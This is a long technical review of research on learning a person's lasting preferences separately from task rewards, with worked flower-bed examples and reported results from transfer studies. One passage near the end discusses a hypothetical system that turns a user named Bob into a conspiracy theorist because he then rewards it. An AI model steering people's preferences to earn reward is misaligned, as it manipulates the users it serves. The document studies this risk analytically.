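Rules are less useful when outcomes are uncertain. If a robot has a small chance of slipping onto the flower bed on every walk, it can obey "never" only by staying at home. If slipping instead carried a penalty of 7, a 1 in 1,000 risk would add only 0.007 to the walk's expected penalty. Designers could also allow a small probability δ of breaking the rule, but then they have to decide how much risk is acceptable. If two hard rules conflict and every route breaks one of them, the robot can't use the rules to choose a route, but it could compare the routes by their penalties.

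A rule takes less information to state than a penalty, since each state is either forbidden or allowed. It also doesn't have to be scaled against the task rewards, which helps when the robot doesn't know how much the person cares about each task. But Scobee and Sastry's method requires every demonstration to respect the rule, so one stumble into the flower bed makes the learner discard it. Kim and colleagues require the demonstrator to be safe only on average. A learner that estimates a finite penalty would only lower its estimate a little after a stumble.

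Detours alone can't prove that a person would never cross the bed. But if the learner knows that no future errand will require a longer detour than the longest one it has seen the person take, it can treat the bed as forbidden without making a mistake.

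## Does separating the two parts improve transfer in experiments?

In several recent experiments, robots did better in a new task because they reused preferences from earlier ones. It is harder to tell whether the gain came from separating a person's intrinsic preferences from the task. To test this, an experiment needs a learner that keeps the two apart, a second learner that differs only in mixing them, and a test task new to both. It also needs real people, because programming a simulated person to want the same things in every task assumes what the experiment is supposed to find out. Most studies meet only one or two of these conditions.

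### From a short assembly task to a long one

The studies with the most participants are about assembly work, where everyone must complete the same steps but can often choose the order. Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, had participants do a short task and then build a model aeroplane. The learner described each step by features that apply to both tasks, such as physical and mental effort. It learned a weight for each feature from the short task, then used those weights to predict the order in which the person would do the aeroplane steps, without any demonstration of the aeroplane task. The study found that preferences did transfer.

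This reward has no separate term for the task. Everyone has to finish the assembly, so the reward only needs to account for the order of the steps. The researchers separate preferences from the task before any learning, by choosing features that aren't tied to one product. This approach wouldn't work for the flower bed, where the better route depends on the errand.

In *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023) added a robot that fetches the part it expects the person to need next. They also dropped the assumption that preferences stay exactly the same, since people get tired and some tasks take more concentration than others. The robot starts with the weights from the short task and revises them whenever it predicts the wrong step.

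The first test used 20 simulated people, with six possible actions in the short task and ten in the long one. When a person's preferences were the same in both tasks, the robot predicted 73% of the actions correctly, compared with 69% for a robot that started with random weights but revised them in the same way during the long task. Learning from the short task first therefore raised accuracy by four percentage points.

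In another test, they reversed each person's preferences between the tasks by changing every weight w to 1 − w. The transferred weights then had no significant advantage over random ones. The robot predicted 69% of the actions when it could revise the weights and still predicted 62% when it couldn't, presumably because the order of many steps depends little on what the person wants.

That makes the results with real people harder to interpret. Electronics For You, a trade magazine, reports that the system was around 82% accurate, but a robot that knew nothing about the person might also score well. Comparing versions of the system is more useful, and Nemlekar and colleagues found that both the transferred weights and the revisions improved its predictions. Participants also spent significantly less time idle than with a robot that only reacted to them. But that robot made no predictions,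 so the time saved reflects the value of predicting in general.

Even the list of features may not carry over. Someone building an aeroplane may care how much space each part takes up, but this made no difference in the short task, so their behaviour there couldn't have revealed the concern. If the person takes a step much earlier or later than predicted, the robot asks them to choose from a list of further features. In a follow-up study, asking helped with people whose choices the original features couldn't predict.

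In USC Viterbi's *Robots Predict Human Intention for Faster Builds* (2023), Stefanos Nikolaidis, one of the researchers, said he expected similar findings when robots help people cook, rearrange furniture or repair a house. The team planned to test this in homes. Cooking differs more from assembly than one assembly task does from another, because a cook's choices depend on taste, timing and other people as well as effort.

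### How to choose the short task

A short task is useful only if people with different preferences do different things in it. *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences* (Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues, 2024) presents two ways to choose such a task automatically. Both start by simulating many possible sets of weights and grouping those that lead to the same behaviour.

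The first score is the information that a task provides about the weights:

H = −(P₁ log₂ P₁ + P₂ log₂ P₂ + …),

where P₁ is the share of all weights in the first group, and so on. If everyone does the task in the same way, there is only one group and the score is 0.

The second score takes the long task into account. For each set of weights, it measures what share of that set's short-task group would also behave the same way in the long task, then averages these shares.

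Suppose there are four equally common types of people, A, B, C and D. A short task in which all four behave differently provides 2 bits of information. An even shorter task that only separates A and B from C and D provides 1 bit. If A and B also behave alike in the long task, as do C and D, the shorter task has the highest possible second score, 1, because the robot will predict correctly without having to distinguish A from B. If A instead behaves like C in the long task, and B like D, the second score falls to 0.5.

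The researchers tested the scores with 22 people who played an assembly game online and 19 who assembled real objects. In the model-aeroplane case, the short tasks took six actions and assembling the aeroplane took 17. Tasks with a high score on either measure led to better predictions, and for some long tasks the researchers used the second measure to find a shorter task that worked about as well.

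The second score saves people time, but it fits the learned weights to one long task. A later task may require the robot to distinguish A from B. If the weights are meant to work for every future task, as θ* is, the first score is safer.

### Adding preferences to a known task reward

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) includes a small experiment that added learned preferences to a known task reward. Its method, SARA, converts movements into lists of numbers and learns what the preferred movements have in common. It then rewards a robot for moving in a similar way.

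In the experiment, a simulated arm had to reach a target, and an imaginary labeller always wanted it to move counterclockwise. The preferred examples were counterclockwise movements to a large, easy target. The non-preferred ones came from an arm trained on the task reward alone, which went whichever way was shorter. The test used a small, harder target. The arm took the shorter, clockwise path when trained with only the task reward, but went counterclockwise when trained with the sum, although this earned it less task reward.

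This is close to θ* + R, but the test target wasn't entirely new. The small target appeared only in the non-preferred examples, so the learner had already seen how not to reach it. The scale of the preference reward was also arbitrary, since SARA's similarity score lies between −1 and 1 regardless of how strong the preference is.

The assistive-arm study, *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, separates the task from the preferences differently. The robot first learns a policy from the task reward. A separate model learns the user's preferences from comparisons between pairs of movements. The original policy then stays fixed while another network adjusts its actions. This network is trained to keep the adjusted actions close to the original ones and also to rank them as the user would.

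The study compared this with two other ways of using preferences. One trained a policy from scratch, with a rough task reward to help. The other fine-tuned the whole original policy on the preference reward. These are the results for a simulated "cautious" user, with the preference score in brackets:

| Task | Task reward only | From scratch | Fine-tuned | Policy fixed, actions adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
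| Feeding | 90% (12.3) | 42% (12.8) | 69% (51.2) | 83% (54.7) |
| Drinking | 78% (16.1) | 35% (17.5) | 61% (40.7) | 70% (48.6) |
| Scratching an itch | 74% (11.8) | 21% (14.5) | 56% (46.3) | 69% (51.6) |

Fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 17 to 21 percentage points, whereas keeping the policy fixed lowered it by 5 to 8. The method trained from scratch had 5,000 comparisons for each task and type of user, a tenth as many as in its original study, which partly explains its poor results. The preference scores are less reliable than the success rates because they come from the same learned model that guided the training. If that model represented the user's preferences incorrectly, a robot that followed it would still score well.

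These results show that a robot can adapt to a user without forgetting its task. They don't show whether the user's preferences transfer, because the researchers trained a new preference model for every task. The 500 test situations were new situations within the same tasks. The researchers could have tested transfer in the simulator, since feeding and drinking use the same six preference costs, including those for high speed, strong force and spilling. For example, a robot could have learned the cautious user's preferences from feeding and then applied them to drinking.

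The study also had eight people try the feeding robot. Each made 200 comparisons, ten after watching the physical arm and 190 from videos. They rated the robot with adjusted actions higher than both the original and the fine-tuned robot for personalisation and overall satisfaction. The fine-tuned robot seemed more personal than the original but no more satisfying. For example, it might slow down for a cautious person but stop the spoon too far from their mouth.

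### Borrowing labels from other tasks

A robot may face a new task with neither a reward nor any feedback from people. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, address this case by reusing feedback from related tasks. For each earlier task, people compared pairs of robot movements and supplied 100 labels. The method then works as follows:

1. A network converts each movement into a list of numbers. Its first layer is different for each task, so robots with different joints and sensors can share the rest.
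2. For each pair of movements, the learner takes the difference between the two lists and compresses it into a point in a *preference space*. The point must preserve which movement people preferred. Training also penalises the network if the points from one task have a different average or spread from those of the other tasks.
3. A reward model learns from the same labels.
4. In the new task, the robot starts with this reward model and makes its own attempts. It compares these in pairs and looks for labelled pairs that occupy a similar position among the earlier ones. The labels of the matching pairs serve as votes on which attempt people would have preferred.
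5. The robot updates its reward model, giving less weight to doubtful votes.

The weight in the last step is the product of two numbers. The first is 0.7 if 70% of the matched labels favour the same attempt. The second falls as the pair becomes less like those in the earlier tasks, and is 0.37 for a pair that the network reconstructs about as well as an average earlier one. With these values, the vote has a weight of about 0.26.

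The penalty in step 2 separates what the tasks share from what distinguishes them, though it does not express these as a sum of two rewards. Like the priors for unknown task rewards, it relies on an assumption about people. If people wanted different things in different tasks, the penalty would bias the learner toward ignoring those differences.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks, seven with robot arms and one with a two-legged walking figure. The learner usually had labels from two or three other tasks. They report that on every task it beat earlier transfer methods, including a method that received 100 human labels for the new task. It also beat a method that used GPT-4o to label movements. It matched and sometimes outperformed robots trained from scratch on the simulator's true reward. When the earlier tasks used a different robot, its performance fell by 5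 to 15 percentage points.

On a physical arm, the method stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and put an object in a container in 6 of 10. PEARL, the closest earlier method, which matches raw movements, succeeded twice at stacking and once with the container. There were few trials, but a total of 13 successes against 3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

To find out what the preference space contributed, the researchers removed parts of the system. Performance dropped most consistently when they removed both the preference space and the network that encodes movements. Removing only the preference space caused a smaller but still noticeable drop. So the separation seems to help, but part of the benefit comes from a better description of the movements.

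The comparison with the method that received human labels is less impressive than it sounds, because that method was designed to train on about 10,000 labels from ten tasks and here had 100 from each of a few tasks. The other comparison method that used labels for the new task got them from the simulator's reward, not from people.

### Did the robot learn a preference or the task?

The labels in the earlier tasks came from people, but the experiment measured how often the robot completed its task. Wang and colleagues checked the borrowed labels against the simulator's reward, so they would have counted a person as wrong for wanting the arm to move slowly even if that made it worse at the task.

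The learned preferences were most strongly related to how much closer the arm came to the object, less to how direct its path was, and least to how smoothly it moved. Approaching the object is part of almost any task for a robot arm, while smoothness is more plausibly something a person wants in general. The robot may therefore have learned mostly how to do such tasks. That is useful, but treating it as a preference is the same mistake as when the robot inferred from where its owner worked that the owner wanted to stay indoors.

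Other results from the study fit this explanation. Labels from a single task were sometimes nearly as good as labels from several, depending on which earlier task it was. Wang and colleagues say that transfer remains an open problem when the new task involves a kind of preference that none of the earlier tasks involved.

Rajaram and colleagues' main transfer test is similar. They used human labels for a *hopper*, a simulated one-legged figure, to train a two-legged *walker*. Because the walker has more joints, they copied the data for the hopper's leg to represent the walker's second leg. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because the two legs of a good walker don't move in step. The walker still did only slightly worse than one trained on labels for walkers.

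The walker has a different body from the hopper, but its goal is nearly the same, since both have to move forward without falling. The method doesn't separate the labellers' general preferences from that goal. The researchers compared the result with training on the walker's own labels and with training on the simulator's reward. A run with shuffled hopper labels would have shown how much the real labels contributed.

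That control matters because a robot that learns from existing recordings can do well even with a poor reward. In another test, on a set of kitchen tasks, SARA's reward correlated at only 0.06 with the simulator's reward. The resulting policy still scored 50.5, close to the 54.0 of a policy trained on the simulator's reward. A good score on the walker is therefore weak evidence that the learner learned the labellers' preferences.

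SARA does tolerate label errors better than a standard preference model, and these errors would otherwise carry over to the new task. When the researchers reversed 20% of the hopper labels, SARA's score on the original task fell from 84.7 to 82.9, while the standard model's fell from 74.5 to 49.8. But SARA scored only 65.8 with 40% of the labels reversed, and the researchers did not repeat the transfer test with reversed labels.

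### Asking people for a reason

People can also explain their choices. Suppose a person wants a robot to fetch a box large enough for toys, and in every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue. A learner may infer that the person wants red boxes. If the person adds "because it's larger", the learner can rule out that interpretation.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, built a method around such explanations. A language model converts the description of the task into a list of numbers t, and the reason into a list u. Another network converts the robot's movement into a list f, and the reward is the dot product f · t. The learner then splits the movement into a part in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

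f = ((f · u)/(u · u)) u + remainder.

With f = (3, 1), t = (2, 1) and u = (1, 0), the reward is 7, with 6 from the reason and 1 from the remainder. Training makes the reason's part predict which movement the person preferred. In the strict version, the remainder should contribute the same reward to both movements. In a looser version, it only has to make less difference than the reason.

When the same reason comes up in several tasks, the learner can reuse what it has learned about that reason. However, the reason's part of the reward is (f · u)(u · t)/(u · u), so it also depends on the task description t. The learner can reuse the meaning of "avoids collisions", but how much collisions matter may change from task to task. In this respect, the method is closer to ELIRL's shared vocabulary than to a fixed θ*.

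The test of transfer used three training tasks for a simulated arm, with 2,000 comparisons and reasons for each. The arm had to push an object, push it past a wall, or pick it up and place it beyond a wall. The new task was to pick up and place an object without a wall. The table shows how often each learned reward favoured the better of two movements:

| Learner | Push | Push, wall | Pick and place, wall | Pick and place (new) |
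|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 87.3% | 89.3% | 57.7% | 54.7% |
| Reasons, no separation | 87.0% | 90.0% | 64.7% | 55.3% |
| Reasons, strict separation | 86.3% | 84.3% | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| Reasons, looser separation | 89.3% | 82.3% | 65.7% | 62.7% |

This is one of the better-controlled comparisons because the learner in the second row received the same reasons but used them only as an additional training signal. In the new task, it did hardly better than a learner given no reasons. Separating the two parts raised accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points, and robots trained on the resulting rewards also performed better in the new task.

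Still, a reward that is right 66% of the time is wrong about one comparison in three, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The separation also made the learner less accurate at pushing past a wall. The new task was one of the old ones with the wall removed, which is an undemanding test of transfer.

A program generated the comparisons and reasons. It calculated the better movement's advantage on each component of the simulator's reward, then picked one component at random as the reason, favouring those with a larger advantage. If three components had advantages of 2, 1 and 0, it would pick them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. People may give reasons that are vague, incomplete or different from what influenced them.

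In further tests, the robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and the researchers swapped the cubes' colours after training. With two training tasks, accuracy at picking up the right cube was 60% without reasons, 62% with reasons but no separation, and 82% with the strict separation. It was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. But the method sometimes did worse than learning without reasons. With four tasks, the strict version was right 86% of the time when the robot had to pull the cube, compared with 91% without reasons. The looser version was right 60% of the time when the robot had to pick up the cube, compared with 71% without reasons.

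In these experiments, the reasons people gave were largely about the task. "The cube is larger" repeats part of the instruction, and "keeps a firm grasp while steering toward the goal" describes how to do the job well. The method separates what mattered for a choice from what was merely present, but it could also help separate the person's preferences from the task if people gave suitable reasons. For example, if an owner explained that they were indoors "because the cupboard is here", the household robot would have the information it lacked.

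### One part for everybody and one for each user

Many personalised reward models split the reward differently, into one part common to all users and another for each individual. The assistive-arm study does something similar with policies. The robot first learns what every user needs, such as food reaching the mouth, so that it only has to learn what is particular to an individual from that person's comparisons.

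This division is common in work on language assistants, but it can be mistaken for the split between θ* and R. Suppose Ann and Ben use a writing assistant, and both generally prefer short texts. For each additional sentence, Ann's intrinsic preference is −4 and Ben's is −2. In an email, politeness adds 1 per sentence, so the totals are −3 for Ann and −1 for Ben. A model that splits by user could describe these totals as a common part of −2 plus personal parts of −1 for Ann and +1 for Ben.

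Now they ask for a report, a new kind of task in which each sentence has a known task reward of 3:

| Value of each additional sentence in a report | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True total | −1 | 1 |
| Task reward plus personal part | 2 | 4 |
| Task reward plus common and personal parts | 0 | 2 |

If the assistant adds only the personal part to the new task reward, it writes too much for Ann, because her dislike of long texts, which Ben shares, is stored in the common part. Including the common part brings the estimates closer, but they are still too high by 1, because that part also contains the politeness that belongs to emails.

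The split by user works well if other people have already asked for reports. If their average total is 0 per sentence, adding the personal parts correctly gives −1 for Ann and 1 for Ben. The model can therefore help with a task that is new to one user but familiar to others, as long as people differ from the average in the same way in each task. For a task that is new to everybody, the assistant needs all of Ann's intrinsic preferences, including those that everyone shares.

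A test for language assistants would have to change the kind of request, not just its wording. Gao and colleagues came close in 2024 with a writing assistant that learns from the user's edits. The assistant infers a preference from each edited draft and writes a description of it. For a new document, it looks up the descriptions from similar earlier documents and follows them. A language model simulated the user, whose preferences depended on the type of document, so the experiment rewarded the assistant more for telling document types apart than for finding a preference that held across all of them.

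The robotics results may not be a good guide to language models. The assistive-arm study argues that adapting a language model often only changes which responses it favours, while adapting a robot changes how it moves and can more easily interfere with the task. An assistant that learned Ann's taste for short texts from her emails could probably still write a competent report. It would be harder to tell whether she wants reports to be short too, but her edits to the first one would help.

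## When does a fixed part plus a task part misdescribe what people want?

Ann's edits may show that she wants short emails but long reports. The model Y = θ* + R can still fit those edits, because the task reward R may favor length more in reports than in emails. The model fails if θ*, her own dislike of length, differs between kinds of text.

### Does a concern weigh the same in every task?

Someone who walks around a flower bed to fetch coffee but tramples it to fetch medicine can have the same θ* on both errands. They may seem to care less about flowers on the second errand, but only the penalty for each minute taken has changed.

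How much a person dislikes noise can depend on the task. Suppose noise has a penalty of 5 per minute for a woman while she works and none while she is at a party. A fast printer at work and music at the party are both loud, and each has a task reward of 3 per minute. She leaves the printer off and plays the music. A learner that knows both task rewards infers from the first choice that the penalty for noise is at least 3, and from the second that it is at most 3. A penalty of exactly 3 would make her indifferent, so it predicts neither choice. With any other fixed penalty, the learner acts the same way in both places and is wrong in one of them. If the two tasks alternate, it errs in every second task indefinitely. The limits on mistakes don't apply here, because their proofs assume that a fixed θ* exists.

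In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard text on choices with several goals, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the condition that noise violates. Two attributes of an outcome are *additively independent* if a person's preferences between gambles depend only on the probability of each level of each attribute, not on which levels occur together. If the person maximises expected utility, their utility is a sum with one part per attribute exactly when this condition holds.

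Two coin flips can test additive independence. The first gives the woman quiet work on heads and a noisy party on tails. The second gives her noisy work on heads and a quiet party on tails. Each has a 50% chance of noise and a 50% chance of a party, so she would be indifferent between them if additive independence held. But she prefers the first by an average of 2.5 per minute.

A fixed part plus a task part can still describe her if the party's task reward includes +5 for noise, which cancels the −5 in θ*. So the additive assumption matters only when R wasn't chosen to make the sum fit, such as when a designer rewarded the robot for serving guests and left out noise.

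A learner may also fail to detect the problem. If how much she cares about each activity is unknown, as in Woodworth and colleagues' model, the learner can give work a weight of 1 and the party a weight of 5. The printer is then worth 3 per minute and the music 15, so any noise penalty from 3 to 15 fits, the same range that fit the flower bed after the coffee and medicine runs. To distinguish the two cases, the learner needs a choice between two general concerns, because the task's weight doesn't affect that choice. Suppose a noisy fan clears smoke from the room. If she turns it off at work but leaves it on at the party, with the same amount of smoke, then either noise or smoke weighs differently in the two places.

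### Making context part of the features

One remedy is to replace the feature "noise" with "noise while working" and "noise at a party". This makes θ* constant again but lengthens the list of features. Ten concerns in five contexts need up to 50 weights, which raises the centroid method's limit on mistakes from 80 to about 400. The learner still has no information about noise in a sixth context, such as a library.

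Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, look for a middle way. They assume that context changes how much a feature matters and leaves the underlying preference alone. A person may always value safety over speed, for example, but distance from the stove affects safety only when the stove is hot. When the reward is linear, it has the form

reward = θ₁ · φ′₁(s) + θ₂ · φ′₂(s) + …

The weights θ don't depend on the context. Each φ′ is a *calibrated feature*, the output of a neural network that adjusts an ordinary feature, such as distance from the stove, to the rest of the state s. If the stove is off, the network should give every distance the same value.

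To train these networks, the robot shows a person two situations and asks which one shows the robot better respecting a single feature. The person can also answer that the two are equal. The robot then learns the weights from ordinary comparisons, in which the person chooses the situation they prefer overall.

The main tests used a simulated robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil, with three features in each case. The learner first received 100 answers for each feature that depended on context. It then had to learn ten new sets of weights, each from a few comparisons. The other learners received the same number of answers in the first stage, but as overall preferences, and had to work out the effects of context from those. The table shows how often the learned reward favoured the better of two situations:

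| Object and features that depend on context | Calibrated, 5 comparisons | Best other learner, 5 | Calibrated, 10 comparisons | Best other learner, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, stove distance only | 80.2% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Block, all three | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup, all three | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil, all three | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

The first row makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers told it which feature depended on context. The simulated people's rewards were also weighted sums of calibrated features, so the separation was correct by construction. The tests changed the weights but kept the effects of context the same, so they show that a robot can reuse what it has learned about hot stoves for people with different priorities. A test of a fixed θ* would keep one person's weights and change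 the context.

Twelve people then taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how heat should affect its distance from the stove. On a scale from 4 to 28, they rated the results 12.3 on average for the uncalibrated features, 19.4 after 25 answers, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. So people can teach such effects fairly quickly, but they don't all want the same ones. Half the participants gave the same general rule for sharp utensils, and the other half gave five variants. One participant wanted the robot's hand to stay further from a hotter stove except when it held a spatula, so the effect of one context can depend on another.

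### A mistake that a person makes in every task

Random mistakes tend to average out, but people also repeat the same mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward and a *planner*, the procedure, including any biases, that turns the reward into behaviour. The learner has to infer both from behaviour alone.

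Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is suitable, since a planner could produce that behaviour whatever the reward. One might hope to rule out such explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour anyway.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
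- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

An explanation can't be much simpler than the behaviour it has to reproduce, and a short program can construct each of these three explanations from the behaviour. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the opposite and the planner pursues the opposite of what they want.

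A sensible explanation has to contain more information, such as how much the last digits of someone's social security number change the price they would pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that this makes it considerably more complex than the absurd ones. Their measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, though they argue that the result holds for any reasonable language.

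They add that observing the person in many tasks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Repeated IRL has one advantage over their setting, because the learner knows each task reward R. This rules out the plain mirror image, in which the person pursues the opposite of their total reward, because such a person would also avoid task points and would do worst at the tasks with the largest rewards.

But no task can rule out a more selective reversal, in which the person pursues R correctly but acts against their own general concerns, θ′, and so maximises R − θ′. If θ′ = −θ*, this person behaves exactly like one who maximises θ* + R, whatever the task. The walker would then like trampling flowers but never do it unless an errand required it.

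Nobody would believe this about the walker, but less extreme errors have the same structure. Suppose the walker wrongly believes that rare orchids grow in the bed. The penalty for crossing would be 2 if they knew it contained only weeds, but they act as if it were 7. Their behaviour on every errand is consistent with a penalty of 7. The detour on the coffee run has a penalty of 3, so a robot that has learned the 7 takes it and leaves the walker 1 worse off than if it had crossed. Amin and colleagues' method wouldn't count this as a mistake, because the walker would have gone round too.

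Varied tasks can reveal an error that changes with the task. Suppose the penalty for crossing the bed is 7, but a ten-minute detour feels twice as long to the walker as it is. With a three-minute detour, the walker crosses when the detour's penalty is above 7. With a ten-minute detour, they cross when it is above 3.5. No single penalty for the bed fits both, so the learner can tell that the model is wrong but not why. Someone who judges time correctly but has an extra penalty of 3.5 for any long walk would make the same choices. If a ten-minute detour has a penalty of 5, the robot should take it if the walker misjudges time, but cross the bed if they dislike long walks.

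The learner therefore needs an assumption about how people make mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. They note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so people must share such assumptions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests *resource rationality*, the idea that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. A learner that assumes this gives more weight to choices people thought about for longer.

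This assumption would help with the long detours. If the walker looks at a map and then accepts ten-minute detours with penalties up to 7, the earlier choices were probably errors. If their choices stay the same, they probably dislike long walks. The assumption also counts against the idea that the walker secretly wants to trample flowers, because their choices should then move towards the flowers with more thought. It doesn't help with the orchids, because thinking longer won't correct a false belief about what is in the bed. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider this approach extremely difficult in practice.

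### When the stated task reward is wrong

So far, the learner has known R correctly. If the stated task reward is R̃ instead, a learner that has worked out the total reward Y subtracts the wrong thing and gets

Y − R̃ = θ* + (R − R̃).

The error in the task reward ends up in the estimate of the person's intrinsic preferences.

Suppose the person is in more of a hurry on another coffee run, so each minute has a penalty of 2, but the designer states it as 1. The learner finds a total penalty of 7 for crossing the bed and 2 per minute, and subtracts the stated 1. It concludes that the person dislikes walking in general, with a penalty of 1 per minute on any errand. Next, the person wants to post a letter, and the designer correctly states a penalty of 2 per minute. The learner adds the extra 1 and crosses the bed, which leaves the person 1 worse off. This is the same error as carrying over an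 old task reward.

If the designer had also understated the letter's penalty by 1, the errors would have cancelled, and the learner would have taken the detour. An error that is the same in every stated task reward does no harm. Correcting it only in new tasks can therefore make the learner behave worse.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that a robot treat a stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. Her reward contains no deliberate judgement about lava because she never considered it, so the robot should interpret the reward in light of the environment she had in mind.

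They assume that Alice is more likely to choose a reward the better it makes the robot behave in that training environment. Let w* be the weights she really wants and w̃ the ones she states. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals that a robot with the stated weights would produce in the training environment. Then

P(w̃ | w*) is proportional to exp(β · w* · φ̃),

where a larger β means that Alice is better at choosing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from w̃ to the probable w*. To do this exactly, it would have to plan with every reward that Alice could have stated, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. In one, the robot computes how it would behave in training with the stated reward, then treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it.

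The method would make the robot on the coffee run less certain. Suppose the designer tested the penalty of 1 per minute on a robot that already knew the penalty of 7 for crossing the bed, in a garden where the detour takes three minutes. The robot correctly went round, but it would have done so with any penalty below 2.33 per minute, so the test supports the stated 1 hardly better than the true 2. If the detour in the next garden takes five minutes, the robot should go round if the penalty is 1 and cross if it is 2, so it has good reason to ask.

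Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid. The training map had only dirt and grass around the targets, while lava covered 5% of the test map. A robot that took the stated reward literally often drove through the lava. A second robot sampled many rewards that fitted the evidence and planned for the worst of them, which kept it out of the lava in the simple versions of the test. It also hit lava less often than the first in a harder version, where it had no separate feature for lava and worked from 50 sensor readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

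Planning for the worst also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as the unexpected pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. They also required rewards to be weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this restriction and requires only that the robot can do approximate Bayesian inference over the possible rewards.

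In repeated IRL, this caution makes θ* less certain, because uncertainty about R carries over to it. Suppose the robot knows only that the task's penalty is between 0 and 2.33 per minute, and that the total penalty is 2. The person's general attitude to walking could then be anything from a penalty of 2 to a slight liking of 0.33.

More stated rewards can reduce that doubt. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines them as independent evidence about one true reward. A learner using this method in repeated IRL would have to let the true reward differ by task, with θ* as the shared part. Independence is also a strong assumption, because a designer who forgets about the neighbours once will probably forget them every time, and the learner would treat ten such omissions as ten separate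 pieces of evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise leave systematic errors by the designer to future work.

### When preferences change

A fixed θ* can't describe someone who stops caring about the flower bed. If the penalty falls to 3 after the learner has narrowed its estimate to between 6 and 7.5, the learner's range stays wrong, as it can after a faulty demonstration. A learner can cope with slow change by discarding old demonstrations, or by revising its estimates during a task, as Nemlekar and colleagues' assembly robot did. But the learner needs new demonstrations regularly to do this, so the number of mistakes no longer has a fixed limit.

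It is harder to decide what a machine should do when it causes the change itself. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a model in which the person's reward function can change at each step, partly in response to what the system does. In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. At first he gives this a reward of −100. Once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he gives it +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original views. What the system should do depends on which of Bob's judgements count:

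| Judgement that counts | Bob starts with his original views | Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead | keeps him converted |
| Bob's at the end | converts him, even if it plans only one step ahead | keeps him converted |
| Bob's at the start | leaves him alone | keeps him converted |
| All that Bob could come to hold | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |

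The third row covers a learner that estimates θ* once and then relies on it. This learner has no reason to convert Bob, but if it meets him after he has changed, it will keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Their example of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows the opposite problem. Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

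The last row is a rule that Carroll and colleagues propose. The system may act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. This allows some influence, but in Bob's case the system may only leave him alone. Designers could instead choose one reward function as the correct one, θ*, such as the one the person would have after reflection. Carroll and colleagues have no objection to this if it leads to good behaviour, but the choice requires a value judgement that data about the person cannot replace. Each of the eight objectives they compare either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious.

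Influence also makes it harder to interpret the main measure of success in repeated IRL, the number of corrections. If a robot keeps crossing the flower bed, its owner may object less and less. The corrections can stop because the robot has learned what the owner wants or because the owner has got used to its behavior.

People may not even have a fixed penalty for the flower bed before they have to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe decisions in three stages. People first evaluate the options in several ways, such as how beautiful or how helpful each is. They then *commensurate* these judgements, or weigh them against each other, and finally decide. The weighing depends on the context, and sometimes people can't do it at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security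 but no political freedom.

If they are right, the stable part of a person may be their ways of evaluating things rather than the weights in θ*. The halving search would still return a number. Suppose a walker has no settled view on whether the bed matters more than any detour with a penalty between 5 and 9. The search makes the walker choose each time and might end at 6.8, although another day's choices might have led to 8.1. A learner could check for this by making the detour slightly longer. A walker who was indifferent at 6.8 would now cross, but one with no settled view would still be unsure.

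*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences exist in layers, from momentary wishes to long-term commitments, and that interaction with a system helps create them. If θ* represents the lasting layer and the task reward covers the rest, someone still has to decide which layer has authority when they conflict, and adding them together is only one possible answer.

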